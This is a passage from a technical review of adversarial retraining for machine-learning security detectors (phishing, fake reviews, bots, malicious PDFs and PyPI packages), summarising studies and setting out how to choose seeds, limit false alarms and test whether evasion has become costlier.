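Seven types of classifier, trained only on real data, did worse on the synthetic samples than on real ones. The average F1 score fell by about 5 points for most datasets and by up to 15 for some. The researchers then added 80% of the synthetic samples to the training data, tested on the other 20%, and concluded that this made the classifiers significantly more resistant. But the test samples came from the same generative models as the synthetic samples added to training, so a classifier could do well on this test by learning what those models produce, even if an attacker's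 altered pages looked different.

Shirazi and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the synthetic samples from real ones, and the best classifier reached an F1 score above 90% on all but the two smallest of the ten datasets. These individual results suggest that most of the synthetic data differed systematically from real websites, although they averaged the scores and concluded that synthetic samples are hard to distinguish.

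Adding synthetic samples made little difference to performance on real, unaltered sites. For each combination of classifier and generative model, the average change in F1 score across the ten datasets was between −0.57 and +1.22 points. The largest average gain came mostly from a 10-point improvement on one dataset, and without it the average would be about 0.2 points. Synthetic samples may help when a particular kind of sample is scarce, such as a rare type of phishing page, but these results don't support using them as a general replacement for new data.

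### Varied evasions of a fake-review detector

Retraining on copies from one attack can leave a detector vulnerable to other attacks. In *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection*, Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018) therefore combine several kinds of evasion in one training set. Their detector flags likely fake reviews on Amazon and Yelp from the number of reviews a product or restaurant receives in a week or month and the distribution of its ratings. A sudden burst of five-star reviews, for example, is suspicious.

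Their method, called DETER, first calculates which ratings a spammer could post to improve a product's average while keeping chosen warning signs low. For products with a long history, the researchers found only nine combinations of warning signs worth evading. They made two further types of evasion for new products. For each group of products, they pooled the altered periods and trained one logistic regression on them. They selected evasions that were profitable to spammers, without selecting products or periods for being weak.

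The comparison below uses products and restaurants with long histories. The scores are AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random spammed period as more suspicious than a random clean one. The ensemble averages the outputs of separate classifiers, each trained for one type of evasion. The most profitable evasion keeps the number of reviews and the change in average rating inconspicuous.

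| Data and evasion | Best single warning sign | Ensemble | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, equal mixture of nine types | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Amazon, most profitable type | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Yelp, equal mixture of nine types | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Yelp, most profitable type | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

DETER did best against the mixtures, which fits the idea that varied training copies help. But a spammer who can choose freely would use the most profitable type of evasion, and the ensemble was clearly better than DETER against that type on Yelp. A defender should therefore check the result for each evasion separately, because a good average can include a poor result against the one attackers prefer.

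The labels in this experiment also make the task somewhat artificial. Ge and colleagues labelled a period as spammed if their program found a way to add fake reviews and as clean if it found none. The two groups may have differed before any fake reviews were added, so the classifier could partly have learned which periods leave room for evasion. A fairer test would include the same periods with and without the fake reviews.

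### Separate copies for clusters and outliers

Another way to add variety is to treat common and unusual samples differently. In the dissertation *Robustifying Machine Learning based Security Applications*, Jan (2020) tried this on bots, programs that visit websites while posing as people. A security company supplied the logs of three websites, and Jan grouped the visits into sequences of 30 requests from one internet address. Jan focused on bots that had got past the company's fixed rules but failed a CAPTCHA.

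Jan first used a clustering method to separate dense groups of sequences from outliers, then used one generative model to produce new bot samples for the dense groups and another for the outliers. Within dense groups, the new samples stayed fairly near known bots and became rarer closer to normal visitors. Among the outliers, they spread more evenly over the space that normal visitors left empty. The split depends on how crowded a region is, which may not match how easily a bot there can evade detection.

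The method helped most when labelled data were scarce. With 1% of the training data, it reached an F1 score of 0.78 on the second website, compared with 0.45 for a neural network without synthetic samples. The score rose from 0.70 to 0.73 on the third website and stayed at 0.90 on the first, where bots already differed strongly from people. With all the training data, the gains were between 0.003 and 0.06. On the second and third websites, using only one of the two generative models gave lower scores than using no synthetic samples, which suggests that the separate treatment mattered. The detectors also differed in design, so the synthetic samples may not account for all of the differences in scores.

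On the second website, with 1% of the data, adding synthetic samples reduced the number of missed bots from 990 to 298 out of 1,986. The share of normal sequences wrongly flagged rose only from about 2.1% to 2.2%. But all the false alarms were outliers, and the detector flagged 611 of the 1,384 normal outliers, or 44%. The detector without synthetic samples had flagged almost as many. Unusual visitors can therefore often be mistaken for bots even when the overall false-alarm rate is low.

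Jan tested adversarial retraining separately. An attack on a substitute model produced 600 altered bot samples, half used for training and half for testing. Retraining raised the ordinary network's detection rate on the test samples from 14.8% to 100%, and that of the detector trained with synthetic samples from 97% to 100%. However, all the altered samples came from one attack on the same small set of bots, so copies of one bot could be in both halves. Jan also didn't report a new attack on the retrained detectors. Before retraining, the detection rate of the detector trained with synthetic samples fell from 97% to 40% when the attacker knew its weights.

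### How many seeds, copies and rounds

None of these five studies chose seeds by evasion cost or compared weak seeds with random ones, and neither did the study of low-confidence spam accounts make that comparison. The PDF experiment shows that 40 random seeds can be enough against a single attack. A defender could start with a similar number, mixing weak and random samples, and add more until results on held-out attack samples stop improving. The defender should also remeasure evasion costs after each round.

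Altering real items limits the number of seeds. EvadeML created 48 versions of a file in each generation and ran for up to 20 generations, so it could test up to 960 versions per seed. With 40 seeds and ten rounds, that is up to 384,000 sandbox runs. Changing feature lists takes far less work. A practical compromise is to make most copies as feature lists with the conserved features fixed, and build a smaller number as real pages or messages to check that the changes are possible.

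A few good copies can have a large effect. The 40 seeds produced at most 400 copies in ten rounds, about 4% of the original 10,062 training files, and retraining on them raised SL2013's result from 16% to 96%. If every malicious sample serves as a seed, the copies can soon outnumber the original samples. With 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate pages, ten rounds could add 50,000 copies, and 92% of the training data would then be phishing. The detector would then give a page whose features are equally common in both classes about a 92% probability of being phishing, up from 50%, even if the copies were all near-duplicates of the originals.

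The defender can limit the number of copies per seed or reduce the copies' total weight. Either step gives up Li and colleagues' guarantee, but avoiding many false alarms may well matter more, since the guarantee covers only the training samples and can be loose. Near-identical copies are the best ones to drop first because they add weight without adding a new disguise.

In the PDF experiment, EvadeML still found many new disguises in the first few rounds of retraining and began to fail noticeably only after the sixth. A single round, as in the comparison with adversarial pruning, is therefore a weak version of the method. The defender should continue until a thorough search finds no new disguises, or until results on separate attack samples stop improving. If new disguises keep appearing after 20 rounds, the features may not be able to separate the classes, and training on more copies will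 mainly add false alarms.

### Setting a limit on false alarms

Before retraining begins, the defender should decide how many false alarms are acceptable. If a mail service receives a million legitimate messages a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% blocks 10,000 of them, and a rate of 0.1% blocks 1,000. After each round of retraining, the defender sets the detection threshold to stay within the limit on unaltered legitimate items kept out of training, then counts how many attack samples the detector catches.

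An overall score such as AUC can hide the problem. After retraining on feature lists, Hidost still had an AUC above 99%, but it caught noticeably fewer malicious files at false-alarm rates below 1%. A detector that flags every PDF with JavaScript would withstand EvadeML, but Tong and colleagues found that it flagged 4% of harmless files and missed 14% of unaltered malicious ones.

The strength of the simulated attacker also affects false alarms. When Tong and colleagues cut the penalty on changes to a tenth in the feature-list search, SL2013 became slightly more robust but did much worse on unaltered files. A smaller penalty lets the search move copies further into the region of harmless files. If a detector can't meet the false-alarm limit, the defender can reduce how much the attacker is assumed able to change, remove the copies closest to legitimate items, or look for a new feature.

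Checking a strict limit on false alarms takes many harmless samples. The PDF study had 4,459 harmless test files, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean only four or five errors. A defender who needs to tell 0.1% from 0.2% with confidence should use tens of thousands of harmless samples.

### Language models and machine-written messages

These experiments date from 2016 to 2023, and none of them retrained a detector built on a large language model or used messages written by one. The procedure should carry over. The main difference is that each copy has to be a complete message, because a detector that reads the text itself has no fixed list of features to alter. A language model can easily reword a phishing message many times, but the defender must check that every version still asks for the password or payment. A version without the request is harmless and would enter the training data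 with the wrong label.

Legitimate senders use language models too. If all the machine-written messages in the training data are phishing, the detector may learn to flag the writing style instead of the fraud. To prevent this, the defender can have the same model reword legitimate messages and add them to the training data, labeled harmless. The test messages should be produced with different models and instructions from the training messages, since a detector trained on one model's rewordings may have learned patterns specific to that model, much as SL2013 became resistant to EvadeML but not to other attacks.

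## Testing whether evasion has become more expensive

A detector that catches every altered copy in its training data may still be easy to evade. To test this, the defender has to attack the retrained detector as hard as the old one, using attack samples that weren't used in training. The defender has to prepare for this test before anyone selects a seed, because some mistakes can't be fixed afterwards.

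### What to set aside before selecting seeds

The defender first sets aside a group of attack samples for testing, keeping all pages from a campaign in the same set because they are often near-copies of each other. If a random fifth of all pages goes into the test set instead, a test page from a three-page campaign has a 96% chance of having at least one of the other two pages in the training data. The retrained detector may then catch disguised versions of the test page because it trained on a near-copy, which is weak evidence that it would catch pages from a new campaign.

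Setting test samples aside only after measuring evasion costs causes another error. Suppose every page has a true cost of 4, but the search finds the 4-unit disguise only half the time and otherwise stops at one that costs 8. If the defender selects the pages with a measured cost of 4 as weak and repeats the search on them, the average will be 6, even though the detector hasn't changed. Had the defender retrained the detector between the two searches, the increase would look like a 50% improvement. Test samples chosen without regard to their measured costs don't have this bias.

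The defender also sets aside the most recent weeks or months of data, including legitimate items, and reports results on that data separately. Attackers and legitimate sites both change, so a detector can do well on held-out campaigns from last year and badly on this month's. The defender should also run the old detector on the same recent data, since its performance may have dropped too.

Finally, the defender needs two sets of legitimate items that neither detector has trained on, one to set the detection threshold and the other to count false alarms.

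### Attacking the retrained detector

As during retraining, the defender sets each detector's threshold to meet the false-alarm limit, say 0.1%, on the first set of legitimate items, then keeps it fixed. The defender then counts each detector's false alarms in the second set and the unaltered attack samples it catches. Without these steps, retraining can appear to work merely because the detector flags more of everything. Suppose the old detector catches 60% of disguised samples with 0.1% false alarms, and the retrained one catches 85% with 1%. If the retrained detector catches only 62% at the 0.1% limit, retraining has gained two percentage points. The old detector might also have caught 85% with 1% false alarms.

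The next step is to attack each detector with a new search. Disguises built against the old detector are a poor test of the new one. In *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques*, Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo (2026) built disguised phishing pages against one detector and tried them on others. A deep neural network misclassified at most 75% of the pages, even when they had been built against another training run of the same network. The researchers attribute this to the random weights at the start of training. So a quarter of the old disguises may stop working after retraining, even if the defender has added no altered copies. But when the search targeted the network directly, the average phishing score of the disguised pages fell below 0.08 for the version that used only features of the page's code.

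The test should include at least one attack that was not used in training and that either searches differently or makes other kinds of changes. The PDF detectors resisted the tool used to retrain them but caught nothing from a different attack.

For every test sample, the defender records the effort required by the easiest disguise found. A sample that passes unaltered scores 0, and leaving it out would make a detector that misses easy cases look better. A sample with no disguise within the effort limit also stays in the results, marked as above the limit. Suppose three samples require efforts of 2, 4 and 6 before retraining. Afterwards, the first still requires 2, and the other two have no disguise within a limit of 8. Averaging only the successful disguises would give 4 before retraining and 2 after, although the detector has improved.

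### The average and the cheapest tenth

These invented results come from 100 held-out attack samples, sorted by evasion cost.

| Samples | Cost before retraining | Cost after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| cheapest 10 | 2 | 2 |
| next 40 | 4 | 8 |
| next 40 | 6 | 14 |
| most expensive 10 | 10 | 20 |
| average | 5.2 | 11.0 |

The average cost of evasion has more than doubled, and the share of samples that an attacker can disguise for 4 units or less has fallen from 50% to 10%. Both changes look like improvements.

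Whether a higher average effort makes evasion harder depends on how the attacker chooses seed pages. An attacker who has to disguise 1,000 pages drawn at random needs 5,200 units of effort before retraining and 11,000 afterwards. An attacker who can choose will use only pages like the ten samples that are easiest to disguise, and needs 2,000 units both times. The higher average doesn't affect this attacker, because it comes from the other 90 samples. If the defender had instead raised the effort for the easiest ten from 2 units each to 4 and left the rest alone, the average would have risen only to 5.4, but this attacker's effort would have doubled.

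The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which kinds of page are easy to disguise. If one in ten kinds is easy, an attacker who tries m kinds at random finds at least one easy kind with probability 1 − 0.9ᵐ, which is 65% for ten kinds and 90% for 22.

In practice, an attacker may have fewer samples to choose from. A phisher targeting one bank's customers has to imitate that bank, so the defender should also look at the samples that need the least effort to evade detection for each important target. Some low-effort samples may be useless to attackers, for example because they imitate a company that has closed. A legitimate page mislabelled as phishing can also need very little effort to evade detection, so the label check applies to the test set too.

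Judging by the tenth of attack samples that evade detection with the least effort is safer than judging by the single easiest sample, which may be a fluke. The result for the easiest tenth is still uncertain in a small test. If 10% of all attack samples need little effort to evade detection, a random 100 will contain between 5 and 16 of them about 95% of the time. Testing both detectors on the same samples removes part of this uncertainty, and testing several hundred samples removes more.

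### Comparing weak, random and high-confidence seeds

To test whether selecting weak seeds is worthwhile, the defender can extend the comparison of selected and random seeds suggested for the spam accounts by training three detectors. The first trains on copies of the weakest seeds, the second on copies of random seeds, and the third on copies of seeds that the original detector caught with high confidence. The defender gives all three the same starting data and the same number of seeds, copies and training rounds, and makes all the copies with the same attack.

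The high-confidence group helps to explain the result. If the detector trained with copies of weak seeds improves most and the one trained with copies of high-confidence seeds improves least, the weakness of the seeds probably matters. If all three detectors improve equally, the benefit comes from the altered copies, and the choice of seeds is unimportant. A fourth detector, retrained from a new random start without any copies, shows how much of the change is due to chance.

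The attack may find few working disguises for high-confidence seeds within its budget, so the detector trained on those seeds would get fewer disguised copies than the others. To keep the numbers equal, the defender can add the closest failed attempt for each seed the attack could not disguise, and report how many copies passed.

Comparing equal numbers of selected and random seeds still favours selection, because it ignores the computing time selection takes. Finding the 40 weakest of 5,000 samples by measuring them all takes 5,000 searches, which picking 40 at random avoids. A second comparison should therefore give the random group the same total computing time, with the extra time used for more seeds or more rounds. If random seeds then do as well, selection isn't worth doing.

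One run of this experiment proves little. In each run r, the defender draws new training and test campaigns, trains all the detectors, and calculates

d_r = q_r(weak) − q_r(random),

where q_r is the cost below which the cheapest tenth of the test samples lie. The average of d over R runs has a standard error of s/√R, where s is the standard deviation of d. Suppose the average is 0.6 units and s is 1.5. After ten runs, the 95% interval extends from about −0.5 to 1.7, so weak seeds may be no better than random ones. After 50 runs it extends from about 0.2 to 1.0. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because runs that draw on the same dataset overlap.

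### Changes that phishers can make

The test is only as good as its assumptions about what attackers can do. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) classifies changes by where the attacker makes them. Phishers control their own pages and addresses, so they can change these easily. Altering the features while the detector computes them, or just before the model reads them, is much harder because it requires access to the detector itself.

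Pierazzi and colleagues had criticized experiments that alter features directly, because there may be no real page with the resulting features. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that such changes are realistic if the attacker has broken into the detector. They are right, but the experiment then tests the classifier against a much rarer kind of attacker. Someone with that much access might simply change the detector's verdict, a possibility the paper leaves out because it doesn't involve the model.

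The researchers built 18 detectors from two datasets, three types of model and three sets of features: 35 that depend mainly on the address, 22 from the page's code, and all 57 together. They attacked each detector in 12 ways and repeated everything 50 times with new random draws of the data. The attacks that were easiest to carry out came from a phisher who knows roughly which features such detectors use but never sees how they classify a page. The table gives the share of phishing pages caught by the detectors with all 57 features. The easy attack in the table changed both the address and the code.

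| Dataset and model | Unaltered pages | Cheap changes to the page | Changes inside the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| δPhish, logistic regression | 86% | 36% | 0% |
| δPhish, random forest | 95% | 77% | 0% |
| δPhish, neural network | 95% | 84% | 4% |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 98% | 32% | 0% |
| Zenodo, random forest | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| Zenodo, neural network | 97% | 94% | 15% |

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the low-effort attack affected the neural network on Zenodo (p = 0.002) but not the random forest (p = 0.22). Yet average detection fell by three points for both. The random forest's results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points compared with 6. The 95% interval for its change in detection runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 8, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect than the one on the neural network. A defender should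 report the interval, since a high p-value may only mean that the test was too noisy.

Some attacks backfired. On δPhish, a random forest that used only address features detected 56% of the unaltered phishing pages and 84% of those with altered addresses. The phisher was guessing, and some guesses made the page look more suspicious.

*Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024) tests 37 changes to a phishing page's code and six to its address. Ten of these changes are invisible to visitors. Against the δPhish random forest with all features, one of the ten cut detection from 95% to 4%, another to 48% and a third to 86%. The other seven left it between 93% and 100%. A phisher who picks one of the ten at random faces an average detection rate of 81%, while one who finds the best faces 4%. Changes that visitors would notice had much less effect.

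The best change also depended on the detector. Yuan and colleagues tried the same change on eight detectors from a public evasion competition, using the ten phishing pages the organisers supplied. It lowered the average phishing score of two detectors from about 0.9 to 0.02, and raised the score of four others by 0.01. Other changes did lower the scores of those four, so a defender who tested one of them with this change alone would miss the weakness.

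The researchers took 100 correctly detected phishing pages from the test data of their first run and made all their altered pages from these. Starting from the same pages makes the attacks easy to compare. A defender who copies this design and redraws the training data for each run should keep the 100 pages, and everything else from the same campaigns, out of every later training set.

### How a stronger search changes the result

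Several detectors looked robust against the low-effort attacks of 2022. In *Adversarial Challenges and Defenses in ML-driven Cybersecurity Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the French research institute EURECOM, Montaruli (2025) tested the same three types of model with a stronger attack. It chooses among 14 kinds of change that preserve a page's appearance and function, and uses the detector's score to decide which to keep. The data again came from δPhish, with 5,511 legitimate and 1,012 phishing pages. Montaruli ran the attack on 100 phishing pages and set every detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%.

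Before the attack, the six detectors caught between 72% and 97% of the pages. Two earlier attacks on page code left detection between 33% and 96%. The new attack reduced detection to zero for all six within 30 queries. The random forest with all features caught 97% of the pages without an attack, 96% and 90% under the two earlier attacks, and none under the new one. A defender who had run only the earlier attacks would have called this detector robust. All six detectors used features of the page's code, and adding address features didn't prevent evasion.

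Lo Re and colleagues used the same kinds of change but tried to make fewer of them. They compared three search methods. Beam search keeps several promising, partly altered pages at each step, simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that makes the result worse to escape a dead end, and Monte Carlo tree search samples possible continuations before choosing a step. They trained five types of model on balanced samples of 4,000 pages from each dataset, minus 100 phishing pages kept for the attack.

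According to the abstract, the searches cut the average detection rate from 80% to 5% on Zenodo and from 82% to 3% on δPhish. The results section reports average phishing scores rather than detection rates, but an average score of 0.05 means at most 10% of the pages can still have scored 0.5 or more. Beam search needed about three changes per page, while Montaruli's attack made about 22 in the same tests.

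The attacks faced the same detectors, so the drop from 22 changes to three came entirely from the search method. If a defender measures three changes before retraining and 22 afterwards, the search method may just work poorly against the new detector. A flat result from one method is a reason to try another. Needing fewer changes may also not save phishers much work. Apruzzese and colleagues note that software can make simple changes to a page within seconds, so 22 automatic changes may take little more effort than three.

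The number of queries may be the greater obstacle for an attacker. Beam search used about 100 queries per page against detectors with all features, while simulated annealing used only 8 to 11. When Lo Re and colleagues allowed every method 36 queries against a random forest, beam search reached an average score of about 0.4, just under the usual threshold, and Monte Carlo tree search almost never got a page past the detector. Simulated annealing and Montaruli's attack worked about as well as before. A defender should therefore state how many queries the simulated attacker had, and include an attack that uses no queries.

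Both studies assume that the attacker sees the detector's exact score. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on a browser's built-in detector that took more than 24 hours of constant queries. They think most phishers won't make that much effort, because their pages soon end up on blocklists anyway. The zero in Montaruli's results is what a determined attacker could achieve, and the results for low-effort changes better reflect what an ordinary phisher might try.

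### False alarms and later data

Lo Re and colleagues also tried adding four anomaly detectors as defences, but left adversarial retraining to future work. Anomaly detectors are programs that flag pages unlike the data they have learned from. Two of them caught about a quarter of the pages disguised by the new searches, and the other two caught roughly half to two thirds. But the detectors also flagged between 7% and 27% of unaltered samples. Flagging 27% of all pages at random would catch 27% of the disguised ones too, so part of the apparent protection comes from flagging many pages of every kind.

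Montaruli did test adversarial retraining, but on malicious Python packages rather than phishing pages. Attackers upload such packages to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and hope programmers install them. The altered packages kept their malicious function but hid the suspicious parts of their code, and 87% of them evaded existing detectors. Retraining on packages altered this way made Montaruli's detector 2.5 times as robust.

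That figure calls for caution because retraining and testing used the same kinds of disguise. More independent evidence comes from 122,398 packages that Montaruli collected daily from PyPI over 80 days, after the period of the training data. Among these, the retrained detector found six more packages with disguised code than the original detector, an increase of 10%. It also found two fewer packages without disguises, a loss that a test using only disguised samples would have missed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that retraining may achieve much less against real attackers than against the simulated one.

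Montaruli then ran the approach for 37 days at two limits on the false-alarm rate. For PyPI, with 91,949 packages, the limit was 0.1%, and reviewers would have had about two false alarms a day. PyPI had ended an earlier malware scanner after two years because it produced too many false alarms. For a software company that monitored 1,596 packages, the limit was 10%, which gave 1.24 false alarms a day. Over the 37 days, that is about 3% of the packages if each package is counted once, well below the 10% limit. Because the false-alarm rate in use can differ this much from the rate on test data, the defender should count false alarms again on recent items before comparing detectors.

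### Weakness that moves to other samples

Retraining can also make some attack samples easier to disguise. It made the false bank page harder to disguise by changing the weights for certificate, links, form handler, domain age and traffic from 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 to 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4. But another phishing page might be on a hijacked site that is old and popular, where the page lacks a valid certificate and has suspicious links and a suspicious form handler. The first detector scores this page −4 − 3 − 2 + 1 + 1 = −7 and blocks it. The retrained detector scores it −1 − 1 − 1 + 4 + 4 = +5 and lets it through without any disguise.

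A training set with many hijacked sites would probably have prevented such a large shift. With only a few, training does little to penalize such a shift. The defender would find the problem only by testing pages unlike the seeds.

Grouping the test samples reveals such shifts. For instance, the defender could retrain on copies from cluster B in the earlier example, then measure how many held-out pages of each kind evade the classifier within budget.

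| Cluster | Test pages | Cheap evaders before | Cheap evaders after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 | 24 |
| B | 30 | 21 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 36 | 36 |

A test on cluster B alone would show an 86% reduction, but nothing has changed over all 100 pages. Attackers who used pages like those in B can switch to pages like those in A.

The clusters must stay the same for this comparison, so the defender assigns each test page to the existing cluster with the nearest centre instead of clustering again. Listing the pages for which evasion became easier also helps. If most of them share a feature value, such as an old domain, the defender knows which attack samples the next round of training needs. The seeds for those samples should come from the training data, because a test page used as a seed can no longer serve as a test. If the defender repeatedly uses test results to choose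 seeds, even indirectly, the final measurement needs campaigns that nobody has looked at yet.
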